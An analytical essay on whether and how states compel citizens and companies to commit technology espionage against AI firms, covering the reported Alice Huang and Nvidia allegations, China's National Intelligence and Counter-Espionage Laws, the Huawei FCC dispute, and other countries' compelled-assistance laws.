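# State compulsion of citizens and companies in technology espionage, and the reliability of coerced insiders

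## What it means for a state to compel espionage

Technology espionage is the secret acquisition of another country's or company's technical knowledge to benefit a government or a rival. A government can wait for volunteers, pay people, trick them, or break into computer networks. It can also use its power over its own citizens and companies to make them help. This matters in practice for AI because a handful of companies, most of them American, hold the most capable systems and employ researchers from many countries.

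In "Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance" (2021), Guive Assadi suggests that states might force unwilling nationals or firms to help with AI espionage, but mentions this only briefly and does not analyse it. The post studies the Soviet spies inside the wartime American atomic bomb project and what their history suggests about AI. Most of these spies acted out of political conviction, so their cases offer little evidence on how people behave under threat.

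### Threats, offers and other ways to get help

Compulsion means getting someone to act by a legal order backed by penalties, or by threatening a loss they cannot reasonably accept. Such threats depend on leverage, which is whatever a state can credibly threaten or withhold, such as relatives' safety, travel, property or a business licence.

A state compels someone to spy only if they comply because refusing would lead to something they cannot reasonably accept. Suppose an engineer at an American AI company has parents in the country where she was born, and an official of that country asks her for source code. He has compelled her if she hands it over because her father would otherwise lose his freedom to leave the country. If she hands it over for $200,000, he has paid her. If he convinces her that her homeland deserves the technology, he has persuaded her, and if she already believed that,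 she is a patriotic volunteer. If he poses as a recruiter who wants a work sample, he has deceived her, and she does not know she is helping a state.

Threats and offers can sound alike, and the usual way to tell them apart is to compare the person's position with what it would have been if nobody had approached her. An offer leaves her better off if she agrees and no worse off if she declines, while a threat leaves her worse off if she declines. An official who "offers" to approve a licence in return for her help, when her brother's firm would have received it anyway, is therefore making a threat.

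The threat or order also has to make a difference to what the person does. Someone who would gladly have helped anyway has not been compelled, even if she lives under a law that could have forced her. Motives can be mixed, and they can change. A recruit who began for money may try to stop, and the service may then threaten to expose what she has already done. If she continues because of the threat, she is coerced from that point on, so a single label for the whole case would be wrong.

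### From a formal order to a favour

Pressure comes in degrees, and the evidence needed to show it differs at each degree.

| Degree of pressure | What happens | What someone would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Formal order | An authority invokes a legal power and tells a person or firm what to do | The order or reliable testimony to it, its legal basis, and the penalty for refusing |
| Explicit threat | An official names a loss that will follow a refusal | The words, who spoke them, and that the speaker could bring the loss about |
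| Implied threat | An official makes a request and lets the person notice what the state could do, perhaps by asking after a relative | The request, the leverage, and a reason to connect them, such as timing or the fate of others who refused |
| Favour that is hard to refuse | Someone whose goodwill the person depends on asks for help and mentions no consequence | That the person expected a serious loss, had good grounds to expect it, and would otherwise have declined |

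The forms of pressure lower in the table are harder to prove. A formal order may leave a document behind, and an explicit threat may leave a message or a witness. A request for a favour leaves almost no evidence except the person's own account of why she agreed. That account is rarely neutral, because a defendant has reason to claim pressure and someone with family still within the state's reach has reason to deny it. Court files and press reports therefore probably undercount the quieter forms. The same difficulty makes quiet pressure easy to allege against almost anybody, which is a good reason to insist on evidence about the particular case.

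To place a case in the top row, an investigator needs some sign that an authority used its power on this person or firm. If a law permitting an order sufficed, every citizen of a country with a broad enough statute would count as coerced, including people no official has ever contacted.

### Who helps, and what they can take

An intelligence officer is an employee of the service. Tatlow's Newsweek article *What Kind of 'Asset' Was Alice Huang—and What Did China Want?* describes one such officer, Xu Yanjun, who joined the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, in 2003 and rose to deputy division director. He posed as a representative of Chinese universities and invited engineers from GE Aviation and other firms to give talks in China. An American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022.

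Engineers who accepted such invitations thinking they were giving a lecture could become unwitting helpers, so no one had to threaten them. According to the US Justice Department, Xu's colleagues copied the contents of visitors' computers in their hotel rooms while the hosts had the visitors out at dinner.

A willing recruit knows whom he is helping and chooses to help, for reasons such as money or, in the case of the atomic spies, conviction. A coerced insider has authorised access to an organisation's secrets, systems or staff, and helps mainly because refusing would bring punishment or loss. A company seeking profit may give a state exactly what it wants without taking instructions, as when a trader resells restricted chips because the margin is high. Intelligence services and journalists often use the word "asset" for a person whom a service uses, whether that person is willing, paid,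 pressured or unaware.

What these people could take from an AI company varies a good deal:

- Model weights are the numbers that hold what a model has learned, and whoever copies them can run the model.
- Code includes the programs that train, test and operate models.
- Research ideas range from a method that someone can explain over lunch to tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people have but cannot fully write down.
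- Chip designs are mainly the property of hardware companies, though some AI developers design chips of their own.
- Model outputs are available to any customer, and a rival can train its own model on them, a practice called distillation.

Copying a model's weights normally requires an insider or a successful intrusion, but collecting its outputs requires little more than accounts. A state that wanted the outputs could therefore pressure a domestic company to collect them, without approaching anyone inside the foreign laboratory.

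### The Alice Huang case

In November 2026 these distinctions became a matter of public controversy after The New York Times reported that US authorities had concluded that Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman also known as Huang Le, was a Chinese intelligence asset. According to that report, she passed information to Beijing while developing a close relationship with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips. The two are not related. The Business Times' *Who is Alice Huang, the exec accused of spying on Nvidia's CEO?* (2026), a Reuters report, relays the allegation but states that Reuters could not verify it. The Straits Times' *Who is Alice Huang, the Chinese exec accused of spying* (2026) summarises newspaper accounts according to which US officials reached their conclusion in 2025.

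A state compels espionage when it uses legal duties or threats to make a person or company gather secrets or hand them over. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that cooperation. Scholars disagree about how far these duties extend, particularly for Chinese companies operating abroad. A general legal duty to cooperate also doesn't show that a particular person was coerced, which requires evidence about that case.

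The chairs of three House committees asked Jensen Huang for a closed briefing (Constantin, 2026, *House chairs ask Jensen Huang to explain reported spy link*), although Newsweek had described a first congressional hearing set for 18 November. They wrote again on 12 November, in a letter also addressed to Nvidia's general counsel and an under secretary of commerce (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang*). On 1 December, House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. In his opening statement he said that he had not believed Alice Huang to be a spy or an intelligence asset, that the US government had never given him a defensive briefing about her, and that he did not believe he had ever given her confidential information.

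He testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. Much of the hearing concerned American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, said that the main questions were "not about who Mr. Huang slept with" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, to be used if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

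#### What the agencies dispute

The fullest account of the disagreement inside the US government comes from Banco (2026), in *Exclusive-US officials divided over Chinese spying allegations following Jensen Huang’s return*, a Reuters report that relies on five unnamed people. American agencies hold intelligence on Alice Huang's contact with individuals associated with the MSS. Officials reportedly agree on those underlying facts and differ over their meaning:

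- A classified memo by Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, indicated that the MSS had recruited her, potentially as an asset.
- The FBI, which is responsible for counterintelligence investigations, has assessed that the intelligence does not show her to be either an officer or an asset.
- The CIA says the reporting does not clearly show that she held sensitive national security information or passed it to China, and leaves open that new evidence may emerge.
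- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called it unclear whether she was an asset.

Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a spy. According to Kanchwala, in *Love, Not Spying?*, officials also told congressional staff that they had no evidence that Chinese intelligence directed her to spy on Jensen Huang, though she stayed in contact with it during the relationship. In the same weeks, officials told staff that Kang Wei, her reported husband, was the more significant figure. Raw Story's *Secret briefing reveals 'more significant figure' in Trump ally's spy scandal* (2026) relays that claim from the New York Times, and the evidence behind it is not public.

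This dispute is partly about facts and partly about vocabulary. Being in contact with an intelligence service, passing it information and taking direction from it are different things. An official who treats regular contact as cooperation will call someone an "asset" sooner than one who wants proof that the person took direction.

Peter Mattis, a former CIA counterintelligence analyst and president of the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute, described three possibilities to Newsweek. She might be an MSS officer, which Mattis considers the least likely. In that case, the MSS would probably have placed her at her company, Megaspeed, because it was already using the firm, and noticed the opportunity with Jensen Huang later. She might instead be a willing recruit who took direction, and either the MSS steered her towards Huang or she saw the value of the connection herself. The third possibility,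 in Tatlow's summary, is that the MSS drew her in after the relationship had begun. This could have involved compulsion, since a service that learns of a useful relationship can threaten someone as well as ask or pay them, but the timing alone would not show that it did.

#### Whether anyone coerced her

No one has established that the Chinese state coerced Alice Huang. The CIA's analysis comes closest to a claim of compulsion. According to Banco, it indicates that she was in touch with the MSS because Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with the intelligence authorities. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, made a similar point publicly in early December, saying that Chinese nationals are "required to share information with Chinese intelligence services". The New York Times took his remarks to have "broadly confirmed" her ties to Chinese intelligence, in a passage quoted in Political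 Wire's *CIA Director Confirms Alice Huang’s Chinese Spy Ties* (2026).

Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law, rejects that reading. Clarke (2026) argues in *No, New York Times* that if the remark confirms anything about her, it equally confirms that all Chinese nationals have ties to Chinese intelligence. He thinks Ratcliffe had in mind the National Intelligence Law, the 2017 statute that requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. Geraghty (2026), in *Enough With the Implausible ‘Alice Huang Might Not Be a Spy’ Spin*, takes the opposite side, citing the same legal duty.

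Clarke has the stronger argument. A duty that applies to every Chinese citizen cannot show what one of them did, and treating it as proof would make nationality the evidence. Her reported contacts with the MSS deserve more weight because they are specific to her, but they do not establish her motive. Nobody has made public an order addressed to her, a threat, or any sign that she wanted to refuse. If the CIA is right that she kept in touch because the law required it, that would be some evidence of legal pressure to stay in contact, but it would not show that anyone forced her to obtain secrets. She was also an executive at an Nvidia customer, not an Nvidia employee, so even if pressure were proven, this would be a case of a state using an outsider to get close to an insider.

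#### Megaspeed and the profit motive

Investigators have had more information about the company. Megaspeed International is a Singapore firm that rents out computing power for AI, and Nvidia lists it as an official cloud partner. It began as a subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese video game company, and then passed to Huang Le Limited. In November 2023, a company owned by a Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong, bought it. Tatlow dates its founding to March 2023, but *Megaspeed's megafast money* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) cites Singapore records, reported by Hong Kong media, that show assets of $75 in 2022 and nearly $3 billion in 2024. The firm was once called 7Road International, so the 2022 figure may date from that period.

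Megaspeed bought at least $4.8 billion of Nvidia equipment. US investigators found that it built data centres across Southeast Asia and rented their computing power to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. Whether it also sent chips into China is in dispute. The US government has reportedly been looking into that since 2024, and one of Banco's sources said CIA reporting focused mainly on Alice Huang's role at the company and "its diversion of US chips to China". Singapore police are also investigating, but Tatlow reported in November that no evidence of illicit transfers had emerged. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. Jensen Huang told the House that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. He told the Senate that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but did not concede any breach by Nvidia.

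According to Banco, many US officials consider the alleged diversion a greater threat to national security than the relationship. The diversion also would not require a spy. Desmond Shum, who spent more than two decades doing business in China, suspects that Alice Huang was mainly a commercial fixer. In *Alice Huang*, Shum (2026) writes that she may also have been a "white glove", a person who fronts for other people's business interests. Shum bases this on her earlier career in finance, where Chinese-language investigations found a pattern of intermediaries and layered ownership that separated the people named on the documents from those whose money was at stake. This is one businessman's inference, and it does not explain the reported contacts with the MSS. It does explain how the chip purchases could have happened without a state order, since demand from Chinese customers cut off by export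 controls would have been incentive enough.

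## What Chinese law requires of citizens and companies

The belief that Chinese nationals must share what they know with China's intelligence services rests mainly on one statute, the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted it on 27 June 2017, and it took effect the next day. Legislators amended it in April 2018.

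Many people take the law to mean a good deal more than a duty to share information. An opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), opens by presenting Article 7 as the Communist Party's public notice that it would force Chinese people and firms to steal from other countries. To get from the statute to that conclusion, a reader has to accept five premises:

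1. The law binds every Chinese citizen and every Chinese company.
2. It binds them abroad as well as in China.
3. The support it requires includes stealing secrets.
4. The state can punish people who refuse.
5. No court can stop an improper demand.

The law's text supports the claim that every citizen and company has a duty to help, and it contains no reliable way to contest a demand. It does not settle whether the duty applies to people abroad. It only weakly supports the claims that helping includes theft and that refusal alone is an offence.

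### The articles that matter

The law gives powers to "state intelligence work agencies" without naming the MSS. The term covers the state security organs, military intelligence and the intelligence units of the police.

| Article | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Every organisation and citizen must support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and keep its secrets. The state protects those who help. | What counts as support, and which law sets the limits |
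| 8 | Intelligence work must follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of people and organisations. | How anyone could enforce this |
| 10 | Agencies may use the necessary methods, means and channels at home and abroad. | Whether private citizens have duties abroad |
| 12 | Agencies may form cooperative relationships with people and organisations and entrust work to them. | Whether a person may decline |
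| 14 | Agencies may ask organisations and citizens for necessary support, assistance and cooperation. | What follows if someone declines |
| 16 | Officers with the right documents may enter restricted places, question people, and examine or take relevant files and articles. | Whether a person may stay silent |
| 28 | Anyone who obstructs lawful intelligence work risks discipline by an employer, a warning or up to 15 days' detention, and prosecution if the conduct is a crime. | Whether refusing to help is obstruction |

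The 2018 amendment did not change the central duty, which is in Article 7. *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), a report by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, quotes the amended law, and Article 7 has the same content there as in the 2017 text.

Much of the disagreement is about the phrase "in accordance with the law" in Article 7. On a narrow reading, citizens owe only the help that another provision already requires, such as letting an officer with the right documents into a building. On a broad reading, the phrase is boilerplate and Article 7 itself creates the duty. The statute does not settle which reading is correct, partly because it never defines intelligence work. Murray Scot Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, contrasts the statute with Executive Order 12333, one of the basic American authorities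 for collecting intelligence, which contains detailed definitions, procedures and prohibitions.

Translators also disagree about the verb in Article 14. Tanner writes that agencies "may demand" help, while Du and Yu (2020), in *China Laws Portal*, use "may require". *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by the Canadian intelligence service (Government of Canada), uses "request". The Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can carry any of these meanings. The choice matters less because Article 7 already obliges citizens to help, even if an agency only requests it.

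Article 12 fits the recruitment of a spy better than Article 14. It allows an agency to form a relationship with someone and entrust work to that person, but does not oblige anyone to enter such a relationship. Other articles add inducements. The state rewards major contributions, protects helpers and their close relatives when their safety is at risk, finds placements for those who need resettling, and gives benefits when someone dies or suffers a disabling injury in the work. The Canadian publication suggests that these promises may address a real worry among agents, because Chinese services have usually left their agents to fend for themselves once an operation ended. The drafters evidently expected that some helpers would need persuading, although that does not rule out pressure on others.

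### The Counter-Espionage Law

A second statute, the Counter-Espionage Law, which the legislature revised in April 2023, imposes firmer duties for a narrower purpose. Its Chinese text, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国反间谍法* (2023), aims to prevent, stop and punish espionage, meaning spying against China. Article 8 obliges every citizen and organisation to support and assist this work. Under Article 32, anyone whom state security officers ask for information or evidence about espionage must provide it truthfully and may not refuse. Article 60 allows a warning or up to ten days' detention for people who deliberately obstruct the officers.

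Chinese legislators explicitly forbade refusal by people who hold evidence about a suspected spy, but not by people whom an agency asks to help gather intelligence. This is one of the better textual arguments for reading the National Intelligence Law narrowly, because it shows that legislators knew how to forbid refusal in plain words. Even so, a statute that does not forbid refusal may still give nobody a right to refuse.

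Officials could blur the line between the two statutes. *Safeguarding Our Future*, a June 2023 bulletin from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, notes that the revision widened the definition of espionage. Besides state secrets and intelligence, the definition now covers any material or data that bears on national security interests, a phrase the law leaves undefined. An officer who wanted a company's files could therefore describe the demand as counter-espionage. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the revision also widened the range of administrative penalties, so that state security organs can impose these themselves as well as pursue criminal cases.

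Tanner expected that implementing rules might eventually clarify the National Intelligence Law's vague clauses, but warned that officials might keep those rules secret. In April 2024, the MSS published two sets of procedural rules, citing both statutes as their basis. CISTEC's *中国国家安全部の国家安全を脅かす事件の行政法執行、刑事事件処理手続に関する規定の発表* (2024), an analysis by a Japanese trade-security centre, highlights the provisions on inspecting phones and computers. The rules cover how officers handle administrative and criminal cases, so they do little to clarify what an agency may ask a private citizen to do abroad.

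### Who has to help, and where

Article 7 applies to "any organization or citizen", and China's constitution treats everyone with Chinese nationality as a citizen. It is slightly less clear whether "organization" includes private companies. The draft of May 2017 explicitly listed enterprises, but the final text does not. Tanner reads the deletion as a concession that softened the law, while the law firm Mannheimer Swartling reads it as a switch to a catch-all term. The firm's reading is more plausible, because a company is an organisation in ordinary usage and no article exempts companies. The disagreement also has little practical effect because, as Tanner points out, officials could still approach a company's staff as individual citizens.

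The law requires citizens and companies to help with the state's intelligence work, but its text does not give citizens a standing instruction to collect secrets. The duty covers foreign-owned companies established in China but, according to Mannheimer Swartling's analysis, not their parent companies elsewhere.

The National Intelligence Law does not specify whether the duty applies to citizens abroad. Article 10 authorises the agencies to work "at home and abroad", but it does not cover the public. Mannheimer Swartling infers that the law "could be construed" to cover citizens living abroad because, unlike China's Cybersecurity Law, it is not expressly limited to Chinese territory. International law generally allows a state to make rules for its own nationals abroad. The firm applies similar reasoning to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It adds that a parent company in China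 could in any case replace a subsidiary's managers or instruct the subsidiary to cooperate.

The firm stated the limits of this analysis. It read an English version of the law literally and interpreted it under public international law, not China's domestic legal system. It did not address what help the law requires.

Later documents have been less careful. *Kinas underrättelselag* (Carlsson, 2025), a brief for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, follows much of the same reasoning and links to the firm's report, but states as fact that the law applies outside China. *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020), a US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) order against the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, also relied on the report and quoted the firm's phrase about an "unusually broad scope of application". The apparent agreement among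 the three sources rests largely on one literal reading of a translation.

A foreign passport does not guarantee that Chinese officials will regard its holder as exempt from the duties the law places on citizens. Carlsson notes that China does not recognise dual nationality and still considers someone a citizen if they take a second passport without renouncing Chinese citizenship. Even renouncing it may not be enough. The Chinese authorities maintain that Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen, has resumed his Chinese citizenship.

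Chinese officials deny that the duty overrides foreign law. The Financial Times quoted Zhang Yesui, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, who acknowledged that citizens and organisations must assist intelligence work but said that "China asks companies to strictly abide by local laws" while abroad. This is a policy statement about companies, and it would be of little use to an engineer whom an intelligence officer had told something different.

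The text can therefore be read as applying the duty abroad, but it does not settle the question. Even if the duty does apply abroad, Chinese police cannot arrest someone in California, so to enforce it the state would have to act through whatever that person has, or will one day have, within its reach.

### Whether support includes stealing

The argument that the required assistance could include theft starts with the law's broad wording. The FCC found no apparent limit in Article 7 on the type of assistance the government may demand. Tanner notes that Article 2 ties intelligence work to Xi Jinping's "overall" concept of national security, which could cover almost any military, economic or technological matter. The Canadian publication adds that the law directs the intelligence agencies to support economic interests, and predicts that they will continue to conduct economic espionage. Acquiring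 foreign AI technology would plainly serve those purposes.

The agencies' broad purpose does not settle what a private citizen must do to serve it, but Articles 16 and 17 of the law give some indication of the help its drafters had in mind. People may have to let officers in, answer their questions, show them files, and lend vehicles, communication equipment or buildings. In each case, the person provides access to something they already have or know. No article describes an agency ordering a private citizen to obtain something from someone else.

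The clauses on legality do not rule out theft either. Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, but nothing in the statute limits the duty to what foreign law allows. Someone who copied model weights from an American laboratory would break American law, but a Chinese agency could still maintain that the request was lawful in China. Amnesty International, commenting on the draft law, concluded that many provisions would conflict with China's obligations on privacy and free expression despite this clause, which was then Article 7.

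AI companies may also have more reason to worry about device searches than about theft. If an engineer visits family in China with her employer's source code on a laptop, officers could ask to examine the laptop under Article 16 or the Counter-Espionage Law, without having to argue that the law obliges her to steal. Tanner points out that Article 16, unlike Article 7, is not limited to Chinese citizens, so a colleague with an American passport could face the same demand.

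### Refusing, and contesting a demand

The four provisions in the chapter on penalties cover obstructing intelligence work, leaking its secrets, impersonating intelligence personnel, and abuses by the agencies' own staff. None punishes a failure to give the support that Article 7 requires. Anyone claiming that refusal is an offence therefore has to argue that it amounts to obstruction under Article 28. Tanner observes that the law neither defines obstruction nor distinguishes it from a failure to cooperate, so an official could make that argument.

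Refusal is riskier when officers are investigating inside China. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's guide *Stopped By The Police On The Street, Now What?*, people who refuse to answer police questions about a case may receive a warning, a fine or administrative detention. State security officers carry police credentials, so someone in Shanghai who declined to answer their questions could face punishment under ordinary police law, whatever Article 28 means. This does not establish that someone in San Francisco could be punished for declining to copy files.

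The premise about courts is better supported. Article 27 gives everyone the right to report agencies that exceed or abuse their powers, requires the authorities to investigate promptly, and forbids retaliation. Some translations use the word "sue", but the procedure the article describes is a complaint to officials. Tanner found no provision for delaying an improper demand or challenging it in court, and thought companies might be able to complain only to the agencies themselves.

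Huawei argued before the FCC that judicial relief was available, but the FCC had little confidence in this. It cited the rule that judges must support the leadership of the Communist Party, and a warning from Zhou Qiang, then president of the Supreme People's Court, that courts must resist Western ideas such as judicial independence. This evidence concerns how judges are likely to behave. The statute itself does not bar them from hearing a challenge, but a company deciding whether to resist a demand would be unwise to count on a court.

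### The dispute over Huawei

Much of the public argument about Article 7 took place during a dispute over telecommunications equipment. In 2018 Huawei was trying to persuade the FCC not to restrict the use of federal subsidies to buy its products. It commissioned a 37-page opinion from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, and two of the firm's lawyers submitted a declaration that the Chinese authorities could not compel Huawei to install backdoors, eavesdropping facilities or spyware in its equipment. Huawei later circulated the opinion in Europe with a review by Clifford Chance, a British firm.

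Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy*, an article from a Czech-based project on China, attacks the credibility of both documents. Clifford Chance's review contained a disclaimer that it "should not be construed as constituting a legal opinion" on Chinese law. One of the Zhong Lun authors belonged to the Communist Party, and Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the Party risk disbarment, imprisonment and torture. The Zhong Lun authors could hardly have published the opposite conclusion, so their agreement with the government carries little weight, though this does not refute their legal reasoning.

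Zhong Lun also answered a narrower question than the one technology espionage raises. Even if no Chinese statute can force a manufacturer to build a backdoor into a product, an agency might still ask one of the manufacturer's engineers to hand over a document. The FCC raised a similar possibility when it noted, quoting a congressional report, that Chinese intelligence services "need only recruit working-level technicians or managers" and could bypass the company's leadership.

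The FCC rejected Huawei's narrow interpretation because the law's text was vague where a limited duty would have needed specific wording, and because Huawei's expert on Chinese law had conceded that his purely legal view did not take political realities into account. The FCC concluded that the law "could reasonably permit" the government to compel Huawei's American subsidiary to carry out espionage, and that even a more benign interpretation would leave too much risk. That standard makes sense for deciding which equipment to subsidise, since a buyer can reasonably avoid a supplier that might come under pressure, but meeting it does not show that the government ever gave Huawei such an order.

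American official sources also agree partly because they share wording. In 2017 Tanner saw signs that the drafters were trying to create "affirmative legal responsibilities" for Chinese and, "in some cases", foreign citizens and companies operating in China. The executive branch's 2020 submission to the FCC used almost the same sentence, but presented the responsibilities as established and dropped the qualification about foreigners. The 2023 counterintelligence bulletin puts "affirmative" in quotation marks and applies the duty to foreign entities, including American ones. It also warns that the law "may force" Chinese nationals who work for American companies in China to assist. People who cite the bulletin as proof of what the law requires tend to omit its notice that nobody should rely on it for legal analysis.

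Chinese institutions have replied that Americans misread the law. *Lies and Truth about Data Security* (2021), from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, accuses the US Department of Homeland Security of misinterpreting it through "malicious extensions and subjective assumptions". The accusation has some force against the claim that the law orders citizens to steal, but less against the complaint that the text is vague, because Chinese legislators chose to leave the main terms undefined.

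### The Beijing hotel case

The MSS itself described the best-documented case of punishment for failing to cooperate with state security officers, in a notice on its official WeChat account on 5 March 2024. Guangzhou's justice bureau reposted the notice ten days later, and Cowhig (2026) translates the reposted version in *Compelling Chinese Citizen Cooperation with PRC Intel*.

According to the notice, state security officers learned that a foreign spy was operating at a hotel. They went to the hotel, showed their credentials and explained why they had come. Two supervisors in the hotel's security department, surnamed Zhang and Ma, delayed them by citing complicated approval procedures and the need to consult superiors. The two men still refused to cooperate after the officers explained the law several times. The supervisors later told unrelated people about the investigation, which the ministry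 treated as a disclosure of state secrets. The Beijing state security organs placed both men in administrative detention, which police can impose for short periods without a court. The notice does not say how long they were held.

This is the ministry's own account, and neither supervisor's version is public. If it is accurate, officials will treat delay and appeals to company procedure as obstruction, at least when someone also leaks. The case is useful evidence about refusal because a foreign company's staff in China might well respond to an unexpected visit the same way, by asking to consult head office. The leak makes the case harder to interpret, since the two supervisors might have received only a warning if they had merely stalled.

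The officers wanted help with an investigation in China into someone they suspected of spying on China, which the notice describes as counter-espionage, and they were in the building when they asked. They did not ask Zhang and Ma to take anything from anyone or to deceive an employer, so the case does not show that the state punishes people who refuse to steal secrets abroad. Police in many countries can penalise people who obstruct an investigation, and the ordinary penalties for obstructing police could probably have produced the same result without the National Intelligence Law.

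A case showing that China punishes people for refusing to spy abroad would need an identifiable person who was asked to obtain secrets from a foreign organisation, refused, and received a penalty traceable to the refusal. Tanner, the counterintelligence bulletin and the FCC's discussion of the law contain no such case. Its absence is only weak evidence that such punishments do not happen. The MSS has good reason to publicise the detention of uncooperative hotel staff, because doing so encourages other people to help catch spies, but it has strong reason to hide a punishment that would confirm it had tried to send someone to steal. The person punished would also have a legal duty of secrecy. The claim that China punishes such refusals therefore remains an inference from the state's general power over its citizens.

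### Whether the state needs the law

The most common reply to any close reading of the statute is that the precise meaning of Article 7 hardly matters if that general power lets the Chinese state punish people with or without a legal basis. Jeremy Daum, a Yale scholar who founded the translation site China Law Translate, titled a 2024 essay *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter*. Critics of Huawei and sceptics about the law both make versions of the point. Sinopsis holds that refusing a request has become nearly impossible "regardless of the actual letter of applicable laws". In response to the Zhong Lun opinion, *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call* quotes Clarke as saying that the pressures available to the government "are not at all limited to criminal prosecution".

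There is some evidence that Chinese services compelled citizens to cooperate before the law existed. The Canadian publication describes the law as official approval for things observers had long seen the services do, including this kind of compulsion. Cowhig, a former American diplomat, recalls that before the law, the Chinese authorities regularly questioned local employees of the US consulate in Chengdu. One employee offered to help him make contacts but advised him to make others on his own, "and don't tell me about them". Carlsson concludes that the law changed little in practice for Chinese citizens, because custom and the basic balance of power are what make it hard for them to refuse.

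The reply is persuasive, but it weakens both sides of the dispute. A narrow interpretation of Article 7 offers little comfort, since officials could apply pressure without citing it. The reply is also a further reason not to treat the article as evidence of coercion in a particular case. If citizens faced much the same pressure in 2016 as in 2018, passing the law did not make any given engineer much more likely to be a coerced insider. The pressure on her would come from what officials could threaten, such as a ban on leaving China or trouble for her relatives.

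The statute may still make a small difference, partly because it gives people notice. An officer who can point to a published article of the law does not have to make a threat, because the person already knows what the state expects. Foreign employers and governments also know about the law, and this has hurt China. According to The Cipher Brief, countries that China spies on responded by scrutinising Chinese citizens and companies in general, and some organisations now use the law to justify screening staff. Sinopsis argues that the law also weakens deniability, because critics of Huawei can now cite the text instead of explaining how the Chinese political system works or revealing classified incidents.

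Article 7 also obliges people to keep secret any intelligence work they learn about, and Article 29 provides for up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution, for those who leak it. An employee who receives a request may therefore commit an offence by telling her employer, even if she does not intend to comply. This makes it harder for the company to help her and removes evidence of how often such requests occur.

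The law also gives people an excuse to comply. A manager who hands over data can tell colleagues that he had no choice, and an official can present the request as a civic duty instead of a personal favour. The promises of protection and compensation make it even easier to agree. The excuse is much weaker outside China. Mannheimer Swartling warns that Chinese citizens working for companies abroad could often break local law by cooperating. An engineer in California who obeyed such a request might be prosecuted in the United States.

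## What other governments can legally order

China is not unusual in making private parties help its intelligence services. The United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Russia all have laws under which officials can order a company, and sometimes an individual, to assist them in secret. How closely these laws resemble China's depends largely on what the order requires:

- An official can order a company to hand over data it already holds, such as a customer's messages.
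- An official can order a company to change its product, for example by removing encryption that stops the company itself from reading those messages.
- An official can order someone to take something from a third party, such as source code that belongs to an employer or a foreign firm.

Only an order to take something from a third party would compel technology espionage in the usual sense. The other orders still matter to AI companies, because a company that runs a chatbot stores what foreign customers type into it and controls the software that protects those conversations.

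| | United States | United Kingdom | Australia | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main powers | Section 702 directives; national security letters | Technical capability notices; national security notices | Technical assistance notices; technical capability notices | Duty to assist the FSB; extra duties on communications firms |
| Who can receive an order | Communications and computing providers and their staff; since 2024, many other service firms; for letters, also banks and credit agencies | Telecommunications operators; capability notices can also go to operators abroad | Communications providers in a wide sense, including foreign ones with Australian users | State bodies and organisations of every kind |
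| What it can require | Help in collecting foreigners' communications; customer records | Keeping or building the ability to give access; other steps for national security | Using an existing ability to help, or building a new one | General assistance; surveillance equipment; means of decryption |
| Who approves | A court approves the yearly programme but not each directive; a senior FBI official signs letters | A minister, then a Judicial Commissioner | The head of an agency, or two ministers for a capability notice | A court for interception; nobody for the general duty |
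| Secrecy | Usual | Usual | Usual, with prison for disclosure | Usual for surveillance |
| How to challenge it | Surveillance court; ordinary federal court for letters | Review by the minister; a special tribunal | Expert assessment of a capability notice; judicial review | Ordinary courts |
| Cost of refusing | Contempt of court and heavy daily fines | A court order to comply | Up to about A$10 million for a company at 2018 rates | Fines; loss of access to the Russian market |
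| Does it reach taking from a third party? | Not expressly, but the 2024 definition comes close | Not expressly, but national security notices have very broad wording | Not through notices; a separate order can reach an employee | Not by order; the law requires consent |

### United States

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of companies in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence first write procedures for choosing targets and handling what agencies collect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which normally hears only the government's side, can approve these procedures for up to a year. The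 government then sends directives to providers and does not need the court's approval for each target.

The definition of a provider includes a provider's officers, employees, custodians and agents, so on its face a directive could go to an individual. One company contested a directive, arguing that it was not a provider. The FISC agreed in a 2022 opinion, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released with heavy redactions in August 2023. Congress then widened the definition further in April 2024 to include any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The new definition exempts homes, community facilities, restaurants and places such as hotels.

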